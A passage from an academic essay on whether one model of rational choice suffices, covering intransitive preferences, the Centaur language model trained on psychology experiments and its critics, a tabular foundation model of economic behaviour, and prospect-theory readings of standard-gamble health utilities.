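The argument is weaker against the rule that produced her preferences. Tversky thought transitivity was one of the most compelling principles of rational behaviour, but he doubted that people who broke it were necessarily irrational. When options are complicated, a shortcut may give nearly the right answer with much less effort than a thorough comparison. People who use a shortcut assume, usually correctly, that nobody has arranged their choices to exploit it.

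Some sellers do take advantage of it, though. Tversky describes a man who plans to buy a basic car for $2,089. He adds power steering because it costs only $78 more, then a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64, because each seems small compared with the price of the car. He ends up with a car costing $2,593, though he would rather have the basic one than pay $504 for the extras. He should probably keep using the rule to choose between job applicants, but not when dealing with car salesmen.

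The philosopher Donald Davidson defended transitivity differently. He thought that it is part of the meaning of "prefers", as it is of "longer than", and that we should interpret people so that their preferences come out transitive. Veit (2024), in *Rationality and Intransitivity*, responds with a comparison from the economist Paul Anand. In sport, a low-ranked team may have just the right players to beat the champions, and nobody finds this illogical. Neither comparison settles whether preferring is more like being longer or more like winning. But monists tend to do what Davidson advised when they find circular preferences, by redescribing the options.

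### Redescribing the options

A monist can say that Tversky's student never faced the same gamble twice. Gamble a next to b is a different option from gamble a next to e, where its lower chance of winning is obvious. On this view, the five choices involve ten options, each appearing in only one choice, so the preferences cannot form a circle.

But transitivity would then also permit every other set of choices, including those of someone who tossed a coin each time. The theorist also can't use the student's choice between a and b to predict his choice between a and e, because on this description the two choices have no option in common.

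Some redescriptions are much better than this. If Jim describes his adviser's choice as "the place nearest to where she is teaching" instead of "the coffee shop", he can look up her timetable and predict where she will want to meet on Friday. He has evidence for the new description apart from the choices that puzzled him.

Other redescriptions imply something about the world that we have no reason to believe. A monist might suggest that the student avoids a when e is available because he would regret passing up the better chance if he then lost. This explains the choice, but it also implies that he would be happier with a if he had never seen e, and Tversky's data provide no evidence for that.

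Economists often object to models of imperfectly rational people on the grounds that some standard model could explain the same behaviour. Spiegler (2011), in *But Can't We Get the Same Thing with a Standard Model?*, examines this objection using a market with imperfectly rational consumers as a test case, and argues that the standard models offered as replacements tend to bring "extra baggage". So a monist who raises the objection still has to produce the standard model and defend everything else it implies.

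In *Unrealistic Assumptions in Rational Choice Theory*, Lehtinen and Kuorikoski (2007) argue more generally that "people maximise utility" is a template with no empirical content until someone specifies what people want, what they believe and what their options are. The economist William Niskanen, for example, explained the growth of government by assuming that bureaucrats maximise their budgets. If he had assumed only that they maximise utility, the explanation would have failed, since a manager who hopes for promotion to another bureau may do better by cutting his budget.

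Lehtinen and Kuorikoski also give monists some support by arguing that a false assumption does no harm if the result doesn't depend on it. If cake sales fall when the price rises, whether or not a few customers have circular preferences, an economist studying prices can safely assume that everyone's preferences are transitive. But this defends the assumption for only one purpose, and pluralists never denied that it was useful for some purposes.

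### Transitivity as a tool

Veit thinks the whole dispute rests on a mistake, because there is no "one true theory of rationality" that could make transitivity correct or incorrect. In his view, whether a model should include transitivity depends on what the model is for. An economist who wants to assign utilities needs it, but a psychologist who wants to know how students compare gambles would be assuming an answer to the question she is studying.

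Veit takes part of his argument from the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik, who noticed that disciplines use "rational" to mean different things. Philosophers and psychologists mostly ask whether someone reasons well, while economists ask whether their choices are consistent. Biologists ask whether an animal's behaviour maximises its fitness, roughly its success in surviving and reproducing.

Veit's best example also comes from biology. In 2007, Alasdair Houston and colleagues modelled an animal trying to survive the winter. The animal chooses between three ways of foraging, which yield equally nutritious food but differ in the chance of finding any and the risk of being found by a predator. When its energy reserves are neither full nor nearly empty, the strategy that maximises its fitness includes circular choices. Each choice looks odd in isolation, but it is part of a long series that,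 as a whole, gives the animal its best chance of survival.

Real animals also seem to have circular preferences. Veit cites studies of honey bees and food-hoarding gray jays, and he refuses to call the jays irrational. The statistical doubts about Tversky's student subjects apply to animals too, since Regenwetter and colleagues included animal studies in their reanalysis. These doubts don't affect the winter forager, because Houston and colleagues derived its circular preferences mathematically.

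I think the forager example supports pluralism less than Veit suggests. We call the forager's choices sensible because they belong to the strategy with the highest fitness. Fitness is a number, so the ranking of strategies by fitness is transitive. A monist can therefore accept circular preferences among meals and require transitivity of strategies instead.

The example does support using different models for different purposes. A biologist needs a model that includes the animal's circular preferences to predict which way it will forage next, and the transitive ranking of strategies to explain why it evolved to forage like that. But this doesn't show that there are several correct answers to how someone ought to choose. Kacelnik's three meanings of rationality don't show it either, because a monist can reply that biologists are using the same word for something else. DesRoches and Wells distinguish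 accounts of what goes on in a chooser's mind from accounts of behaviour alone. Only accounts of the first kind can be used to criticise the chooser's reasoning, so a biologist who measures fitness and a philosopher who objects to circular preferences may not be disagreeing.

### A growing library of models

Veit had already defended a broader pluralism about science in *Model Pluralism* (2020). He starts from the weak claim, which almost everyone accepts, that different phenomena need different models. His own stronger claim is that scientists need several models for almost any aspect of any phenomenon, whatever their goal. This implies that even a single purpose usually needs more than one model, which goes further than saying that different purposes need different models.

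One of Veit's reasons comes from the biologist Richard Levins, who argued in 1966 that a modeller can maximise at most two of generality, realism and precision. In the case of the gambles, a psychologist who measures the smallest difference in probability that one student notices can describe that student's choices realistically and precisely, but the description won't generalise to other students. Veit also mentions weather forecasters, who predict better with a set of models than with the best one alone.

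In *Economics Rules* (2015), the economist Dani Rodrik takes a similar view of his own discipline, arguing that economists make progress by adding new models and rarely by discarding old ones. His motto is "It's a model, not *the* model." He gives the example of the Nobel laureate Jean Tirole, who frustrated journalists because he couldn't sum up his research in a sentence. Tirole had built different models for different industries and denied that governments could regulate railways in the same way as intellectual property.

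The philosophers Till Grüne-Yanoff and Caterina Marchionni objected to Rodrik in 2018 that pluralism about models is viable only if there is some procedure for selecting the right model for a purpose. Without one, they argued, new models would eventually amount to "non-processable white noise". Veit (2021) sets out this objection and replies to it in *Model diversity and the embarrassment of riches*.

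They described three ways selection could fail. Economists might vary a model's assumptions and find that the conclusion depends on every one of them, so they can't discard any version as redundant. There might be too little evidence to tell which assumptions are true. Or a government might have to act before anyone had time to compare the candidate models. Rodrik thought models come with something like a user's guide, but Veit finds this too optimistic.

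Veit replies that giving up pluralism wouldn't remove the problem of choosing a model. A monist who wants one general model also has to choose it from many candidates on incomplete evidence, and then make it serve conflicting goals. He also says that no one should expect a general procedure for choosing, because it is a craft, like a plumber's choice of tools, and depends on details that no rulebook could list. Scientists often don't need to choose, because they can learn more from a set of models together than from any one of them.

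Veit is right about the monist, and right that a procedure for every case is too much to ask. But we can still expect someone who uses one model instead of another to give a reason that other people can check. The plumber can do this because everyone can see whether the sink still leaks, and a forecaster can once the day's sales are known.

Combining models works best where there is a result to check. For example, if two models forecast sales of 600 and 800 loaves and the bakers sell 720, the average forecast of 700 is closer than either. Now suppose that one model ranks Tversky's five gambles from a (best) to e (worst) for a particular student, and another ranks them in the reverse order. Averaging the two rankings leaves all five gambles tied, which neither model implies, and no later result will show which ranking was right. Veit's reply therefore leaves much of the objection unanswered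 when the purpose is to find out what someone wants.

### Which choice was the mistake?

Suppose an observer watches a student make each of the five choices once, and assumes that the student has a transitive ranking and made exactly one mistake.

| Choice treated as the mistake | Inferred ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| e over a | a, b, c, d, e |
| a over b | b, c, d, e, a |
| b over c | c, d, e, a, b |
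| c over d | d, e, a, b, c |
| d over e | e, a, b, c, d |

All five rankings fit the choices equally well, and each gamble ranks first in one of them. Assuming as few mistakes as possible may also be unwise. If the student wants to maximize his average winnings, his ranking is e, d, c, b, a, and four of his five choices were mistakes.

Observing many choices by the same person doesn't solve the problem. Under noisy rationality, the odds multiply along a chain of choices. The student who chose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e 15, 17, 16 and 17 times out of 20 should therefore choose a over e at odds of about 385 to 1, but he chose a only 3 times in 20. An observer who fits the rule to all ten of his pairs will get five almost equal utilities, which imply that he chooses b over c about 56 per cent of the time. He chose it 85 per cent of the time. The observer would conclude that he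 hardly cared which gamble he got, although he had a clear preference in most pairs.

The observer could ask the person to explain his choices. One of Tversky's students said that he took the higher payoff when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. This rule explains all his choices without treating any as a mistake, but it doesn't tell an adviser which gamble to buy for him. Tversky also cites evidence that people who notice their choices are circular tend to change them to remove the circle. An adviser who follows the revised choices has decided that they count for more than the original ones. Economists who judge welfare from inconsistent choices need to make a similar decision, and they can't base it on the choices alone.

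## Centaur and the attempt to predict all behaviour with one model

Until recently, predictive monists had no serious candidate for their one model. Expected utility covers gambles and Tversky's lexicographic semiorder covers comparisons between a few attributes, but neither can predict how many words from a list someone will remember. Since 2024, psychologists have trained language models on data from many experiments at once, and the results are the strongest evidence so far for predictive monism.

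### Newell's call for unified theories

Allen Newell, a founder of both artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology, complained in 1973 that psychologists were collecting isolated findings and explaining each one with its own small model. In 1990 he argued that only unified theories of cognition could bring this growing knowledge "under intellectual control". He wanted a single set of mental mechanisms that would account for patterns across many experiments (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, *Not Even Wrong*, 2025). The best-known attempts to build such a theory are two computer systems, Soar and ACT-R.

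A theory of this kind rules out some patterns of behaviour. Orr and colleagues point out that no serious theory of cognition allows memories to become easier to retrieve as time passes, or people to remember long lists better than short ones. Newell was therefore a monist about explanation as well as prediction. He wanted to know how the mind produces behaviour, and his twelve criteria for a theory included learning from the environment, operating in real time and being realisable in a brain.

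### How Centaur works

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* that a model able to predict and simulate behaviour in any domain would be an important step towards a unified theory. To build such a model, they started with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, trained to predict the next word in a text.

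Psych-101 is a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what the participant saw on each trial, which key they pressed and what happened next. The collection contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, who played slot machines, memorised lists, chose between gambles and learned to sort objects into categories.

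Finally, they fine-tuned Llama on these transcripts, which means they continued its training on them. At each point where a participant had responded, the training raised the probability that the model assigned to that response. The rest of the text served only as context. Binz and colleagues left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained extra ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. Training took about five days on one graphics processor. They called the resulting model Centaur.

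They scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −(1/N) Σ ln p(the choice the person made)

Here p is the probability the model assigned in advance to the choice a person made, and N is the number of choices. Lower scores are better. Guessing evenly between two options scores ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that assigns 57 per cent to every actual choice scores 0.56, and one that assigns 64 per cent scores about 0.44.

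| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar game, new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machines, with a third machine added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For the test on new people, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with 14 models from the research literature, including prospect theory, a psychological model of risky choice. Centaur beat them in every experiment but one, though its average advantage was a modest 0.18 standard deviations.

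The other tests changed the experiments. In one game in Psych-101, players choose a spaceship that usually flies to one planet but sometimes to another, and look for treasure where they land. Centaur also predicted players' choices in a version with magic carpets instead of spaceships. It did well when researchers added a third slot machine to a game with two, although Psych-101 included other games with more than three. The specialised model's score of 0.98 was poor partly because Binz and colleagues had fitted it to the game with two machines. A psychologist studying the new game would have refitted it. The reasoning questions were a harder test of how well Centaur generalises, since Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept logical reasoning out of the training data.

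In an earlier study, people watching economic games predicted the moves of human players better than those of artificial players whose moves had matching statistics. Centaur showed the same pattern, with 64 per cent accuracy on human responses and 35 per cent on artificial ones. These figures apply only to this study and not to Centaur's accuracy in general. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that the difference means Centaur captures something important about human cognition. The difference also means that someone who wanted to beat the artificial players would need another model.

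### Forecasting the next choice and acting like a person

The caterer's rule from the lunch counter, "the same as last Tuesday", can predict a regular customer's choices quite well, but a customer simulated with the rule will never change her dessert. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, suspected that Centaur might have a similar problem, because most of its tests had given it the person's earlier choices.

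In one test, Centaur played a game with two slot machines by itself. One machine paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and after fifty rounds the odds swapped. A learner should notice the change within a few rounds and switch. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did. But when the models played by themselves, Llama switched more like the learner, while Centaur adapted only weakly and in some runs never switched.

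Binz and colleagues had also simulated Centaur playing a game that tests how people explore. Centaur earned 54.12 points on average, compared with 52.78 for people, and explored about as much as they did. Namazova and colleagues used the same game but looked at how choices changed with the number of rounds left. People try uncertain options more when they have time to use what they learn, but Centaur's choices didn't show this effect. So a simulated player can match people's average score without responding to the situation as they do.

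Namazova and colleagues also found that a specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which wasn't in Psych-101. In this test, people have to work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. The result counts directly against predictive monism, at least with Centaur as the one model.

### Does Centaur use the task?

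Another worry is that Centaur predicts people's choices from their past choices and makes little use of the task they are doing. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could beat specialised models even when they removed the information about the task and left only the sequence of past choices.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and either deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with one to choose J every time. Centaur beat the specialised models on all four tasks without instructions, and on two with only past choices. It also beat them on all four when instructed to choose J, although a model that followed that instruction would have predicted the participants very badly,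 since they had never received it. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. Live Science asked Centaur's creators about this but had received no answer when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*

The order to choose J is weaker evidence than it looks. Centaur was meant to predict the participant, not follow the instructions, and the rest of the transcript showed the participant often pressing other keys, so a good forecaster would stop expecting J. Liu and Ding also acknowledge that Centaur's forecasts became worse in all three conditions, so it was using some of the information they had removed. Their result is still a problem for forecasting experiments that nobody has run yet, because the instructions may be the only information available.

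Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader version of this test on eight smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived when they removed information:

R = (ln k − NLL after removal) / (ln k − NLL before)

With k possible responses, guessing scores ln k, so R is 1 if the model predicts as well as it did with the full information and 0 if it does no better than chance. Across 27 experiments, R was 0.84 without the instructions. When Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what people saw and the feedback they got with vague phrases such as "some points", R fell to −0.12. When they left only past choices, R was −0.26. Xie and Zhu's finding held for the two sequential tasks they had used, but not on average across the experiments.

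A model with no useful information could still score 0 by giving every response the same probability. Scores below 0 suggest that the vague transcripts misled the models as well as depriving them of information, so the test may exaggerate how much the models normally rely on the details. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that these models only continue a pattern of key presses. Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials, which hardly affected predictions in a task with independent trials but did affect them in a task where each offer depended on the previous answer.

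### How large must the model be?

Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. A model with only 0.6 billion could match their reproduction of Centaur on new people in familiar experiments if fine-tuning added enough trainable parameters. They think the models may be close to a noise ceiling, the best score any model could get given the randomness in people's responses.

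The models' performance varied much more on eighteen unfamiliar experiments, and the larger models did better. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model that Oh and Gobet had not fine-tuned. Training on 160 experiments had therefore made the models excellent at predicting those experiments, but most were rather ordinary at predicting others.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), by Centaur's creators Binz, Akata and colleagues, reports more favourable evidence from Psych-201, a larger collection they assembled with 208,021 participants. On tasks it had not been trained on, Centaur predicted people better than the model it came from, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. This doesn't contradict Oh and Gobet, who compared their small models with the best untuned model of any size they had, because a model can improve with fine-tuning and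 still predict worse than a bigger one. Together, the two findings suggest that training on experiments partly carries over to new ones.

### Prediction without a theory

The first version of the Centaur paper, *Centaur: a foundation model of human cognition* (2024), called the model "the first real candidate for a unified model of human cognition". The published version is more cautious and leaves the task of turning Centaur into a unified theory to future research. Many psychologists doubt that Centaur can be turned into such a theory.

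In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues argue that Centaur was never severely tested on the effects that matter to psychological theory, that it lacks the basic limits of a human mind, and that predicting behaviour successfully doesn't explain it. Bowers describes two of their tests in a Science news story, which Kritik Bakis republished as *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025). Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and it could be made to respond in one millisecond. These results also count against Centaur as a predictor, because anyone who used it to predict results on an unusual memory test could be wrong by a factor of more than thirty.

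Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur leads away from Newell's goal, towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition". Binz and colleagues had claimed that it met most of Newell's criteria, but Orr and colleagues reply that this confuses the training process with the finished model. The training process can fit almost any pattern, but the finished model is frozen and doesn't keep learning as people do. It also doesn't model how long a mental step takes. And because the same method could fit data from creatures whose memories improved with age, its success does little to explain why human memories fade.

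Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, assessed Centaur's cognitive plausibility, meaning how far it works in the way a mind does. Their framework covers how closely a system's structure follows that of a mind, how general the system is, and how well its performance matches people's. They also gave other language models a description of the treasure game, without training them on it. Some predicted players about as well as Centaur, and models without the special training also matched brain scans to a similar degree. Da Pelo and colleagues call it an "ascription fallacy" to treat human-like output as evidence of human-like mechanisms. If quite different systems fit the same choices equally well, the fit can't show which of them works like a person.

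When The New York Times asked Binz whether the model pointed to a new theory of the mind, he conceded, "Centaur doesn't really do that yet, at least not out of the box." He hopes psychologists will use it as a benchmark for their theories.

He and his colleagues had already tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. The language model DeepSeek-R1 produced the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and follow the best expert only to break a tie. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not, and found that people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. They therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. On a measure of misfit that also penalises complexity, the score fell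 from 181.7 to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's 72.5.

This is a good answer to the charge that Centaur can't contribute to explanation, but it is an odd result for a monist, because the explanation is a short formula for one kind of choice. Centaur helped the researchers find the formula by showing how much was left to explain, and they needed both models.

### Good choosers and good forecasters

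Binz and colleagues' 2026 paper also offers evidence on whether one model can both advise people and predict them. Companies turn a raw language model into an assistant by training it further to follow requests and give correct answers. On Psych-201, this training made models worse at predicting people, by 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. These effects are small, but in the Qwen family of models, the decline for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations.

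A likely reason is that people make mistakes, and training a model to avoid mistakes makes it predict fewer of them. In *S1CogBench*, Hou (2026) found a similar split on the card sorting test. Of seven openly available models, the one with the highest sorting accuracy predicted people's choices worse than chance. The best predictor was Minitaur, a small version of Centaur. But the models' ranking depended partly on how Hou turned their probabilities into actions, and in a slot machine game one model was best at both playing and predicting people. A monist could also hope for a single system that gives correct answers when someone wants advice and humanlike answers when someone wants a forecast, though the system would still need to be told which was wanted.

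### Aguiar's test of a single utility function

It is unclear what makes Centaur one model. Being a single program is not enough, since a program that looked up the best specialised model for each experiment would not be a unified account of choice. Psych-101 can't resolve this because it doesn't follow the same person from one experiment to another, so it can't show whether someone's choices about risk help predict her patience or generosity.

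*Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (Aguiar, 2026) used data from a thousand American adults who had each answered 26 questions in eight domains, including known risks, losses, waiting for money and sharing it with others. Each question was a list of choices. For example, every row might offer the same lottery ticket or a sum of money that grew down the list, and the participant would mark the row where she switched from the ticket to the money.

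Aguiar hid all of a person's answers in one domain and predicted them from her answers in the other seven. He used TabFM, a model that Google had trained on artificial tables of data, without training it further, but he gave it 100 other people's answers to the hidden question. In the main test, on 100 new people, its forecasts were off by 3.54 rows on average, compared with 4.29 for always guessing the median answer. Half of its forecasts were within two rows of the true answer, compared with 40.5 per cent of the median guesses.

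Aguiar then scrambled the visible answers, so that each "person" was a mixture of different people. The share of forecasts within two rows fell to 32 per cent, so the advantage came from using answers that all belonged to one person. Personal details such as age and education were much less useful than choices. In a test that hid only one answer at a time, 69 per cent of forecasts based on a person's other choices were within two rows, compared with 32 per cent of those based only on personal details, which was worse than the median. Binz and colleagues found much the same in 2026, when adding personal details to a language model's instructions made almost no difference to its predictions about individuals.

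Next, Aguiar asked whether a single utility function could do the predicting in all eight domains. For each person and question, TabFM produces a long list of numbers before it makes its forecast. Aguiar compressed the list to 128 numbers, z, and used one formula to turn them into an "ideal" answer μ between 0 and 1:

μ = Λ(α + β·z)

Λ is a function that squeezes any number into that range. The same α and β apply to everyone and every question. If s is the share of rows on which a person takes the left-hand option, the utility of her answer is

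V(s) = −|s − μ|

Suppose a list has ten rows and μ is 0.62. Taking the lottery in six rows has a utility of −0.02, and taking it in three has a utility of −0.32. The model therefore predicts six.

| Forecast | Within two rows of the actual answer |
|---|---|
| TabFM's own forecast | 71.0% |
| One utility function for all domains | 65.8% |
| The same, fitted without the domain in question | 63.2% |
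| Median answer | 40.4% |

By a related measure of error, the single function kept 85 per cent of TabFM's improvement over the median, and 78 per cent when Aguiar fitted it without any answers from the domain being predicted. It also reproduced much of the pattern of correlations between traits across people, though it made the correlations too strong.

In this part of the study, TabFM still had the person's other answers in the same domain, as well as the 100 sample answers to the question itself, so these impressive figures don't mean that a formula learned from risk can predict patience from scratch. When Aguiar removed all sample answers from the domain in a separate exercise, TabFM's normalised error was 0.277, hardly better than the median's 0.281.

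### What the single function measures

Aguiar's "one utility function" measures how close a person's answer is to the one the model predicts for her. It doesn't provide a common scale on which she weighs money, time and fairness against each other, though the phrase suggests one. Her predicted answer has a utility near zero on every list, whether the list involves one dollar or a thousand, so we can't use the function to work out how much money she would give up for a fairer split. Her attitudes to risk and waiting are implicit in the 128 numbers.

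Any forecast can be rewritten in this form. If a caterer expects a customer to choose cake on 75 per cent of days, he can say that her utility is highest at 75 per cent and falls as she moves away from it. As Lehtinen and Kuorikoski said of utility maximisation in general, this has no content without further assumptions. Aguiar finds that one simple formula, with the same coefficients throughout, can recover the forecasts for all eight domains from TabFM's numbers. This is a real discovery about how people's answers are related, as TabFM represents them. It supports predictive monism much more than it supports monism about true preferences.

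Aguiar is careful about welfare, saying that his function ranks only the answers available on the lists people saw and that extending it to new options would require TabFM's representation to stay stable. But the ranking can be a poor guide to welfare even on the original lists. Suppose a participant misreads percentages and so turns down a lottery she would have liked. If her other answers show the same confusion, a good model will predict that she turns this lottery down, and the function will give her mistake the highest utility.

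### How far predictive unity reaches

Predictive monism is now a reasonable position for the kinds of laboratory experiment that Psych-101 covers, because a single model, Centaur, predicts the next choice better than almost all the specialised models. Its advantage is much less certain in unfamiliar experiments, and when it has to simulate a person without seeing a real person's earlier choices. These are limits of today's models, and more varied data, starting with Binz and colleagues' larger collection, may reduce them.

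However, we can't use better forecasts alone to identify which choices are mistakes. In a slot machine experiment, we can call it a mistake to stay with the worse machine because we know what each machine pays and assume that the player wants to win. Neither that knowledge nor that assumption comes from the forecast. When she chooses between 50 dollars today and 60 in a month, we have no comparable way to tell which choice would be a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even a complete record of behaviour doesn't determine preferences, and a perfect forecast is at most such a record made in advance.

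## A patient's answer about risk, read through three models

Health economists rate how good it is to live in a given state of health with a weight on a scale where 0 means as bad as being dead and 1 means full health. They often infer this weight from one answer to a hypothetical question. Multiplying the weight by years of life gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, so ten years at a weight of 0.6 count as six QALYs. Health services use QALYs to compare treatments for very different illnesses.

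The standard gamble is one way to get the weight. Suppose an interviewer asks a woman with severe arthritis to choose between living with it for the rest of her life and having a treatment that would either restore her to full health or kill her immediately. The interviewer varies the chance of success until the woman finds the two options equally good. She settles on an 85% chance of full health and a 15% chance of death.

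Oliver (2003) explains in *The internal consistency of the standard gamble* that some health economists regard this method as the gold standard, because medical decisions nearly always involve risk and the method follows from the axioms of expected utility theory. The main alternative, the time trade-off, involves no risk. Patients say how many years in full health would be as good as, for example, ten years with arthritis. If a patient answers six, the weight for arthritis is 0.6.

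### Three readings of 85%

Expected utility gives the simplest reading. If full health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, her arthritis must have the same utility as the gamble:

U(arthritis) = 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85

This assumes that an 85% chance counts for exactly 0.85 when she makes up her mind. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments suggest that it counts for less. In 1992 they asked 25 people how much money for certain would be as good as various gambles. If people think a 90% chance of $100 is worth only $71, for example, then 90% has a decision weight of 0.71. Their participants typically overweighted small probabilities and underweighted large ones, a pattern that Tversky and Kahneman summarised in a formula:

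w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

At γ (gamma) = 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate for gains was 0.61. For our patient, 0.85^0.61 is about 0.906 and 0.15^0.61 is about 0.314. Their sum is 1.220, which raised to the power 1/0.61 is about 1.385. So w(0.85) is 0.906/1.385, or about 0.65. If we replace the probability with this weight and change nothing else, her arthritis has a utility of 0.65.

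Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979 and revised in 1992, includes these weights but also holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Losses count for more than gains of the same size, which is known as loss aversion. Researchers usually assume that the patient's reference point is the outcome she can have for certain, here life with arthritis. Full health is then a gain of 1 − U, and death is a loss of U. She is indifferent when the two balance:

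w⁺(0.85) × (1 − U) = λ × w⁻(0.15) × U

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses, and λ (lambda) is the strength of loss aversion. Solving for U gives

U = w⁺(0.85) / [w⁺(0.85) + λ × w⁻(0.15)]

Tversky and Kahneman estimated λ at 2.25 and γ for losses at 0.69, which makes w⁻(0.15) about 0.217. The utility of her arthritis is therefore 0.654 / (0.654 + 2.25 × 0.217), or about 0.57.

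Prospect theory gives a utility of 0.65 if the patient's reference point is death, so that every outcome is a gain. Moving the reference point to life with arthritis, without loss aversion (λ = 1), would raise the utility to 0.75, because the weight on death would fall from 0.346 to 0.217. Loss aversion then lowers it to 0.57. The utility inferred from her answer therefore depends heavily on her reference point, which her answer doesn't reveal and prospect theory doesn't specify.

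### One model to measure, another to advise

Decision analysts traditionally used expected utility twice, first to infer a patient's utilities from her answers and then to calculate what she should do. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) kept expected utility for the calculation but used prospect theory to infer the utilities. They reasoned that people's answers violate expected utility, so an analyst who assumes the answers follow it will infer biased utilities and give bad advice, even with a good decision rule. They proposed corrected utilities for cases where nobody can work through the biases with the patient.

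This is pluralism in practice, because the analyst uses prospect theory only to describe how the woman chooses and expected utility only to judge how she should choose. The two models would contradict each other if both were used to describe her, since only prospect theory implies that she underweights an 85% chance. A monist about rationality can accept this division of roles, and the correction relies on such a monist's view that expected utility is the right standard for advice.

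Suppose a surgeon now offers her a real operation with a 70% chance of full health and a 30% chance of death. An analyst's recommendation depends on both models.

| Utility of arthritis | Model used to advise | Lowest chance of success at which to operate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Expected utility | 85% |
| 0.65 | Probability weighting | 85% |
| 0.57 | Full prospect theory | 85% |
| 0.57 | Expected utility | 57% |

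In the first three rows, the analyst measures and advises with the same model and so recovers the answer the patient gave. In each case the analyst would advise against the operation. An analyst who measures with prospect theory and advises with expected utility would recommend it, even though the patient said she would want an 85% chance. This may be good advice, but the analyst needs a reason to think the patient's answer overstates the odds she should demand.

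### Testing the correction

One reason to doubt people's answers is that the answers conflict. In their 2001 experiment, Bleichrodt and colleagues compared the standard gamble with a method that fixes the probability and asks which guaranteed outcome would be as good as the gamble. The two methods should give the same result under expected utility. Their results differed, but the correction removed the discrepancy.

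Oliver tested the standard gamble for internal inconsistencies by asking thirty people, mostly students, about gambles over length of life. The median participant would give up 20 certain years for a gamble between 40 more years and death only if the chance of the 40 years was at least 90%. For giving up 10 certain years, the median was 75%. If the gamble's worse outcome were 10 more years instead of death, someone who gave both of those answers and followed expected utility would give up the 20 years for a 60% chance of 40, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.90. People tended to want better odds than their other answers implied.

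Oliver found significant inconsistencies in three of seven comparisons under expected utility. Correcting only for loss aversion reduced the number to one, correcting only for probability weighting raised it to five, and correcting for both left it at three. His sample was small, but if he is right, we should drop the probability weights and keep the loss aversion parameter, λ, which would give our patient's arthritis a value of 0.72.

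*Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) reported a larger comparison, also with mixed results. It measured two health states with five methods, using 65 economics students over five sessions. One method was the standard gamble. In another, students gave the smaller chance of full health that they considered as good as a 35% chance of living in the impaired state, with death otherwise in both gambles. For 24 years in the milder state, the median answer was 0.68 in the standard gamble and 0.17 in the other method. Under expected utility, the second answer implies a weight of 0.17/0.35, or only 0.49.

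Tversky and Kahneman's parameters turn 0.68 into about 0.40 and, if people take death as their reference point in the second question, 0.49 into about 0.70, so the gap reverses and widens. Across all five methods, expected utility left six to nine of the ten pairs of methods significantly different, depending on the health state and the number of years. Prospect theory left four to seven with these parameters and one to four with parameters fitted to the students' own answers. The fitted parameters do better, but they were chosen to make the methods agree, and prospect theory has more parameters to adjust than expected utility does.

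Expected utility did well when both options were risky, and prospect theory improved on it mainly when one option was certain. Bleichrodt and colleagues concluded that it may be too optimistic to expect a single model to explain all the answers. These results are some evidence against predictive monism, even within this small family of questions.

Another problem with standard parameters is that people differ. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured loss aversion and probability weighting separately for each of 97 students. The median λ was 2, close to Tversky and Kahneman's figure, but a quarter of the students were at 1 or below and a quarter were above 3.5. With Tversky and Kahneman's weights, a λ of 1 would put our patient's arthritis at 0.75, and a λ of 3.52 would put it at 0.46. Probability weighting was weaker than in the experiments with money, and 42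 per cent of the students showed the opposite pattern for gains. The students' median values would put the arthritis at 0.69.

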